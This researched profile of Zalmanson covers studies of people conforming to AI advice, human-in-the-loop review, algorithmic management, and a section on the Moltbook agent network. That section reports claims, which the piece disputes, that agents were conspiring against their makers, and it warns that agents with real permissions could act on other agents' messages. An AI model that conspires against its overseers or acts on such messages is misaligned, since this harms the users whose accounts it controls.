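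People conformed significantly more to the humans than to the AI that gave no reasons. AI advice with reasons had more influence than AI advice without them, and its influence did not differ significantly from that of the humans. However, each group had only about 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between humans and explained AI. The scoring is also confusing. Venerina and colleagues describe the score as the distance from the control group's answers and treat a smaller distance as more conformity, yet they chose scripted answers that opposed the control group's.

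Their most useful result for Liel and Zalmanson's theory comes from asking people to answer twice, once aloud and once on a private form. In the human group, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6 percent for AI that gave reasons and 0.8 percent for AI that did not. People apparently said things they did not believe to please the other humans, a sign of normative pressure, but hardly anyone did this for the AI. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?"

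This does not refute the experiments on images. Moral dilemmas have no obviously correct answer, and six people speaking in turn probably exert more pressure than one recorded voice. But Tsuchiya and Baba also cite earlier research in which people doing simple perceptual tasks conformed less to robots and virtual avatars than to humans. Liel and Zalmanson may have found the opposite because the human advice in their experiments reached workers through a screen, with nobody there to disapprove. A good test of their explanation would be to ask crowd workers for a second answer, after telling them that neither the AI nor the employer would see it. If workers switched back to "bicycle", the case for social pressure or fear of losing pay would be much stronger.

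### What this means for a human in the loop

Many organizations rely on a human in the loop, a person assigned to check or approve an AI system's output. Liel and Zalmanson's results suggest that some people will spot an error and approve it anyway. But the workers they studied were doing small online jobs, and professionals with more training and responsibility might be more willing to object.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that either a human or an AI system had assigned it. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. When the grade was too harsh, teachers were less likely to correct it if they thought it came from AI, and the resulting unfairness was 22 percent greater,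 according to Monash University's *AI blind spot*. They corrected overly generous grades at similar rates whatever the source. Teachers may have taken a harsh grade from AI as a sign of rigor, since a general discomfort with contradicting AI should have affected both kinds of error.

Even without knowing the exact cause, employers can plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and avoid scoring reviewers on how often they agree with the system. They can also explain to reviewers how a mistake would affect other people, since people conformed less when they thought their decisions mattered. A second opinion may help too. In experiments with 348 people, Tsuchiya and Baba found that a single dissenting AI on a panel reduced the pressure to conform, much as one ally did in Asch's experiments, although wide disagreement confused people.

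Watching reviewers more closely could backfire. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to categorize images with AI recommendations and offered them a chance at a longer contract, based on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, workers followed its recommendations less often and performed worse.

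## What does he say in public about AI and human agency?

Zalmanson argues that people are too ready to hand their judgment over to AI, and that the companies selling it and the employers promoting it should take more responsibility for the results. He isn't asking anyone to stop using AI. He usually starts from his own research when he talks about the present, though he sometimes goes further than his results support, and his claims about the 2030s are forecasts.

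### From "autopilot" to the "paradox of control"

In May 2022 Zalmanson told Bleizeffer about his early results with Liel and said he worried that people who manage their dealings with AI badly could end up in "autopilot" mode, which might "create accountability issues and jeopardize our human agency". The two problems are related because someone who approves whatever the system recommends has hardly made a decision, so it is difficult to hold her responsible for it.

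By January 2025 he was more pessimistic. Elon University had asked experts how AI might change "core human traits and behaviors" over the next decade, and Zalmanson (2025) answered with an essay about a "paradox of control". He wrote that people feel they command perfect digital servants while the companies behind the software, and in some cases governments, gain control over their choices and relationships. He predicted that by 2035 personal AI agents would be the main way people see and deal with the world.

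This could happen when a woman books a vacation. She tells her AI agent where she wants to go and how much she can spend, and it books a hotel. She gave the order, but the agent chose which hotels to consider, and its maker decided how it ranks them. As she keeps using it, she knows less and less about the hotels it leaves out.

How much power the company gains depends on who controls the agent. John Smart, a futurist who also answered Elon's question, shared the worry about the next ten years but could imagine trustworthy open-source personal AIs after that. People could inspect and change such software, so its maker would have less power over them.

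Zalmanson's essay contains no data. It is mostly about the future, but he also claims that professionals already turn to algorithms instead of people for advice, because an algorithm is always available and never judges them. The interview about Natural Intelligence gives this only limited support. Zalmanson told Globes that people make AI "a kind of intimate advisor", and Schachter, the company's technology chief, said managers ask it about dilemmas involving their staff. Neither said AI had replaced advice from colleagues, and Natural Intelligence is only one technology company, while the essay's claim is about professionals in general.

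### The doctor who only checks

In the essay, Zalmanson says he thinks the jobs that seem safe from automation because somebody has to oversee the AI may become the most "psychologically constraining" of all. He imagines a doctor who no longer diagnoses patients and spends the day validating the AI's assessments. Whenever she disagrees with one, she has to decide whether to trust herself. She also gets less practice at diagnosis, so her skill declines and she becomes less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

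His experiments with Liel are relevant to the doctor's self-doubt, but they cannot show that she would lose her skill, since nobody followed the participants for years. To test the prediction, researchers would have to measure how well doctors diagnose without AI, both before they start using it and some years later. A hospital might prevent the decline by having doctors diagnose some patients unaided.

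Other experts shared much of his concern, but their agreement is weak evidence. For *Being Human in 2035*, Anderson and Rainie (2025) invited more than 2,000 experts and heard from 301, nearly 200 of whom wrote essays. They call the exercise "nonscientific" because the sample was not random. People with strong worries may also have been more likely to reply. Of the respondents, 48 percent expected AI to do more harm than good to people's confidence in their own abilities, and 16 percent expected the opposite. Respondents also expected mostly negative change in people's sense of agency.

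For decision-making and problem-solving, however, the experts' most common prediction was mostly positive change. These are the abilities that the doctor in Zalmanson's example is supposed to lose. As for AI's overall effect on being human, half expected good and bad changes in fairly equal measure, 23 percent expected mostly bad changes and 16 percent mostly good ones.

### Why he thinks managers are exposed

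Zalmanson thinks managers may be more vulnerable to AI than workers. In a 2025 interview for The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, he pointed out that software already does much of what managers do, such as assigning tasks, monitoring performance and evaluating results. He expects there to be fewer middle managers, with smaller jobs, though he doesn't expect them to disappear. One human supervisor might oversee hundreds of workers while algorithms do the rest of the managing.

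He traces this view to 2016, when he and Möhlmann asked Uber drivers to name the person they reported to and none could. The drivers' only contact at Uber was with technical support. Zalmanson thinks support staff in such a company become managers by default, because they have to explain the system's decisions to workers and sometimes overrule those decisions. For example, a driver whose account the app has suspended may be afraid she can't pay her rent, and the person answering her may know only how to reset a password. Zalmanson says that most support staff have no training in conflict or crisis management, and that companies, which he did not name, are realizing they need mature full-time professionals instead of part-time students.

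The Uber research supports what he says about drivers. His claim that the same logic is "creeping into traditional workplaces" needs other evidence. According to his own project description on CORDIS, understanding of such workplaces is limited because most research has been on gig platforms. The claim about one supervisor for hundreds of workers is therefore a forecast.

His later comments complicate that prediction. In May 2026 AIMLAB announced a podcast about the Natural Intelligence study under a headline that mentioned "a Much Larger Management Layer". The same month, Zalmanson told Globes that companies should treat all their employees as managers, since an employee who uses AI has to delegate work and check its quality. Both predictions could come true if fewer people hold the title of manager but many more do some of a manager's work.

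### Who is responsible when an employee delegates to AI?

If an employee gives a task to an AI agent and the result is bad, her manager has to decide whether to blame her or the agent. Zalmanson told The Innovator that managers now oversee "people overseeing machines" without clear rules for doing so. He also described a vicious circle in which managers expect more from employees who have AI, so employees delegate more to keep up. They then get less practice using their own judgment and may eventually become dispensable.

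In May 2026 he blamed employers more directly. He wrote in *The Double Language of the AI Race* that companies tell employees to adopt AI and work faster, but also to catch every error and remain accountable for everything. He called this "a managerial fiction", because the time saved depends on not redoing the work. If a report takes four hours to write, and AI drafts it in ten minutes but checking every fact takes three hours, the employee saves 50 minutes. An employer who expects her to save nearly four hours is in effect asking her to skip the checks.

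There is some evidence that these problems are real. An unsigned Hebrew post on the AIMLAB site describes a *Harvard Business Review* article on "workslop", AI output that looks polished but leaves the effort to whoever receives it. In a survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 41 percent remembered a particular case that had affected their work. The figure does not show how often workslop occurs, or whether the time lost outweighs the time AI saves elsewhere.

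Zalmanson therefore advises companies to decide who is accountable for decisions made by AI, by people or by both, and how to report that up the management chain. He says companies now expect employees to manage AI agents without any management training, and that they should train them to do it. If companies want people to use AI, he says, they should take responsibility for its errors and for the time spent reviewing its output. He admits that nobody has a settled guide, and has called the question of how to adapt management "a moving target".

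He told Globes that AI needs a permanent budget because managers are wrong to think they can do an AI project one year and move on to something else the next. He said companies should also appoint "AI Champions" and teach their leaders to recognize which work to automate. He added that people need MBA studies "more than ever before", though he has an interest in that claim because he teaches MBA students.

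His advice does not fully address the problem he raised in his own essay. He told Globes that people will move into oversight and control as AI takes over more tasks, and that managers will have to keep them alert. Those roles are much like the doctor's job he warned about 16 months earlier. With clear accountability, the doctor would know that a missed error is her fault, but that wouldn't give her the practice she needs to spot one.

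### When is it right to trust the machine?

Zalmanson told The Innovator that companies are right "to some extent" to expect AI to make supervision fairer, more consistent and more efficient, and that workers may benefit too. Software can apply the same standard to everyone, without a human boss's favorites or bad days, although the standard itself may be unfair. AIMLAB's unsigned *When There’s No Boss, There’s the System* also lists consistent evaluation as an advantage, and includes the loss of transparency and human context among the drawbacks.

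He has also become more positive about AI in communication. In the Elon essay, he feared that company-controlled software would filter people's relationships. But he told Globes that when an employee uses AI to check that she has understood an email from abroad, or that her reply won't offend, this "reduces friction in the organization". AI also lets employees write software or analyze data without waiting for a specialist.

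Zalmanson acknowledges that AI is often better than people at specific tasks. Following it can therefore be good judgment. In his 2018 study with Gunaratne and Nov, for example, advice from an algorithm improved people's retirement savings. But in the interview with The Innovator, he described a ride-sharing fleet in which AI handles navigation and dispatch, and asked how drivers would know when to override the AI if it is wrong 10 percent of the time.

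Some arithmetic shows why this is hard. Out of 100 instructions, 90 are right, so a driver who always obeys makes 10 mistakes. Another driver catches half of the errors, which saves her 5 mistakes, but she also overrules a tenth of the good instructions, which adds 9. She ends up with 14. If all mistakes are equally costly, overriding helps only when:

error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of good instructions overruled

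If an AI system's instructions are wrong 10 percent of the time, a driver has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a bad instruction as a good one to improve on them. Few people could do that without information the system lacks, such as that a road has just closed. The better the AI gets, the harder it is to improve on its instructions, and the stronger the case for obeying them. But if some errors are dangerous, it may be worth overruling many good instructions to avoid one dangerous one.

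The people in Liel and Zalmanson's experiments, by contrast, could do the task perfectly on their own and had nothing to gain by deferring to the AI. Their mistakes are therefore striking, but the results are weak evidence about work in which the AI is usually more accurate than the person.

Zalmanson sometimes overstates these results. He told The Innovator that "a growing number of people" accept nonsensical AI outputs without question, and told Globes that people agree "more and more" with AI's biases. Most participants did not conform, and the published experiments compare people under different conditions rather than over time, so they cannot show that conformity is growing. "Without question" also fits poorly with his and Liel's explanation that people notice the error but feel uncomfortable disagreeing. People conformed less when they thought their decisions mattered, which suggests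 that they can stop deferring to AI automatically when they see a reason to.

### An escape from thinking

By 2026 Zalmanson was applying the same worry to life outside work. In *AI Is Becoming an Escape Button for Thinking*, posted on May 14, he discusses a *New York Magazine* article about people who use ChatGPT to cheat at their hobbies. He finds it almost comic that some had used it in escape rooms, since friends pay to be locked in together and get stuck on puzzles.

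Zalmanson argues that AI lets people escape from challenge, much as smartphones let them escape from boredom. He thinks some difficulties, such as bad forms and pointless tasks, deserve to disappear, but others are how people learn to think. A student who struggles with an essay may discover that her argument doesn't work, but if a chatbot writes it, she never finds out. He says AI treats both kinds of difficulty the same way.

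The escape-room story is only an anecdote, but other research supports part of the argument. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist who took part in Elon's canvassing, wrote that most people find mental effort unpleasant in most circumstances, so it would be natural for them to use AI to avoid it. In experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, people with access to AI almost stopped answering "I don't know", even though its advice was wrong. Similarly, Zalmanson pointed out from the magazine article that ChatGPT could not see the room and did not really help. He concluded that people sometimes turn to AI because asking it calms them down.

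None of this shows that people who avoid difficulty with AI become worse at thinking. Users also have more choice than the image of an escape button suggests. A student can ask a chatbot for a hint, or for the weak point in an essay she wrote herself. Bart Knijnenburg, a computer scientist at Clemson University who also responded to Elon, thought AI could either support people's intellectual work or erode it, depending on how people develop and apply it. Zalmanson might reply that the student has to choose the hint every time, even though the full answer is just as easy to get.

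### A social network for machines

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote while humans mostly watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built it with his own agent, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Some observers took the agents' conversations as signs that they were socializing, or even conspiring against their makers.

Zalmanson disagreed in *The Bot Who Mistook His Glitch For A Pet*, posted on February 12, 2026. He argued that the format and its incentives explain the behavior, because a language model will write like people on social media if someone gives it a feed and upvotes. One agent wrote that it had a "pet", a recurring glitch in its own behavior, and invited others to share theirs. He thought the format had turned a technical fault into a human-sounding story, and that readers were quick to see a personality in it.

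The programmer Simon Willison had a similar explanation but put more weight on training. He said chatbots learn from text that includes science fiction and act it out on Moltbook. Humans can post there too, as Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* points out, so a strange post may not come from an agent.

Even if Zalmanson is right that a post's style comes from the format, the post may still report something true. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests looking for real causes and effects. If an agent complains about an annoying project, one can check whether the project exists and whether agents complain more when a project has many bugs.

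He was more worried about what would come next. He predicted that people would build many more such networks and that some would connect to real systems with real permissions, at which point the risks "won't stay theoretical". An agent that writes stories about its glitch does little harm, but one with access to a bank account could act on any message from another agent. There was already some reason for concern, since Platformer judged the software behind Moltbook's agents unsafe for people without serious technical expertise.

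### Regulation, AI safety and policy

Zalmanson's most direct statement on AI safety is in *The Double Language of the AI Race*. He wrote it after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman asked people to lower the tension. Zalmanson found the request understandable, but strange coming from an industry whose leaders had spent years warning that AI could be dangerous. He wrote that tobacco companies hid the harm their products did, while AI companies advertise the danger and present it as a reason to leave the technology in their hands. Many of those who warn the loudest also resist regulation. He says companies that want to talk about risks to society "should accept real oversight".

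This is a charge of inconsistency, and it is harder to prove than Zalmanson suggests in the post. A company can believe that AI is dangerous and still think a particular law would make things worse, for instance by holding back careful developers more than careless ones. He does not name any law that a company opposed, so the charge is difficult to check, and he does not say what real oversight would involve. He takes no position in the post on how likely the dangers are, and he does not call for a halt to the AI race, which he says almost nobody with power wants to stop.

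In an earlier post, *The AI race isn't happening only between countries* (January 2026), Zalmanson explained why individuals are unlikely to hold back either. He wrote that AI use is "barely regulated" and that people who don't use it feel at a disadvantage. Each person gains by using more AI but isn't billed for the electricity, water and computing power it uses. He compared this to the writer Malcolm Gladwell's example of theatergoers who send their self-driving cars around the block for two hours instead of parking, which fills the streets with empty cars.

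Elon Musk's answer is a fleet of robotaxis, whose operator would have a reason to avoid empty trips. Zalmanson gave him some credit for this, but noted that whoever runs the dispatch system would have enormous power. He expects regulation and coordination to solve such problems, with powerful private companies doing the regulating. This forecast may underrate governments. A city could, for example, charge empty cars for using the road, whoever owns them.

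His direct influence on policy is hard to establish. According to his Israel Young Academy biography, his work has informed discussions in the Knesset (Israel's parliament) and the US Congress, but the biography names no hearing, report or bill. The wording could mean that he testified, or only that a briefing for legislators cited one of his papers.

### The festival, virtual reality and poetry

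Zalmanson also addresses these subjects as an artist. In 2011 he founded the Print Screen Festival in Holon, near Tel Aviv, which brings internet researchers and activists together with artists who work on digital culture. His installations and performances deal with surveillance, digital labor and algorithmic control, according to his biography for the TLV Sparks summit. Tel Aviv University says he uses AI algorithms in some of his art.

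Zalmanson's virtual reality work about bystander syndrome premiered at the 2021 Tribeca Film Festival in New York. Bystander syndrome is people's tendency to do less in an emergency when others are present, partly because each assumes somebody else will act. An employee who lets an error through because the AI has already checked the work is in a similar position, although Bleizeffer's short description of the piece does not mention AI.

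His book of poems is closer to his early research. His colleague Sharon Toker told Bleizeffer that a decade of work on trust and commitment to online platforms had led to both the book and his papers. Poetry festivals abroad have invited him, and comparative literature departments have asked him to teach master classes. Zalmanson said that if he weren't a professor, he would be a writer or a journalist, because they communicate ideas to a wider audience.
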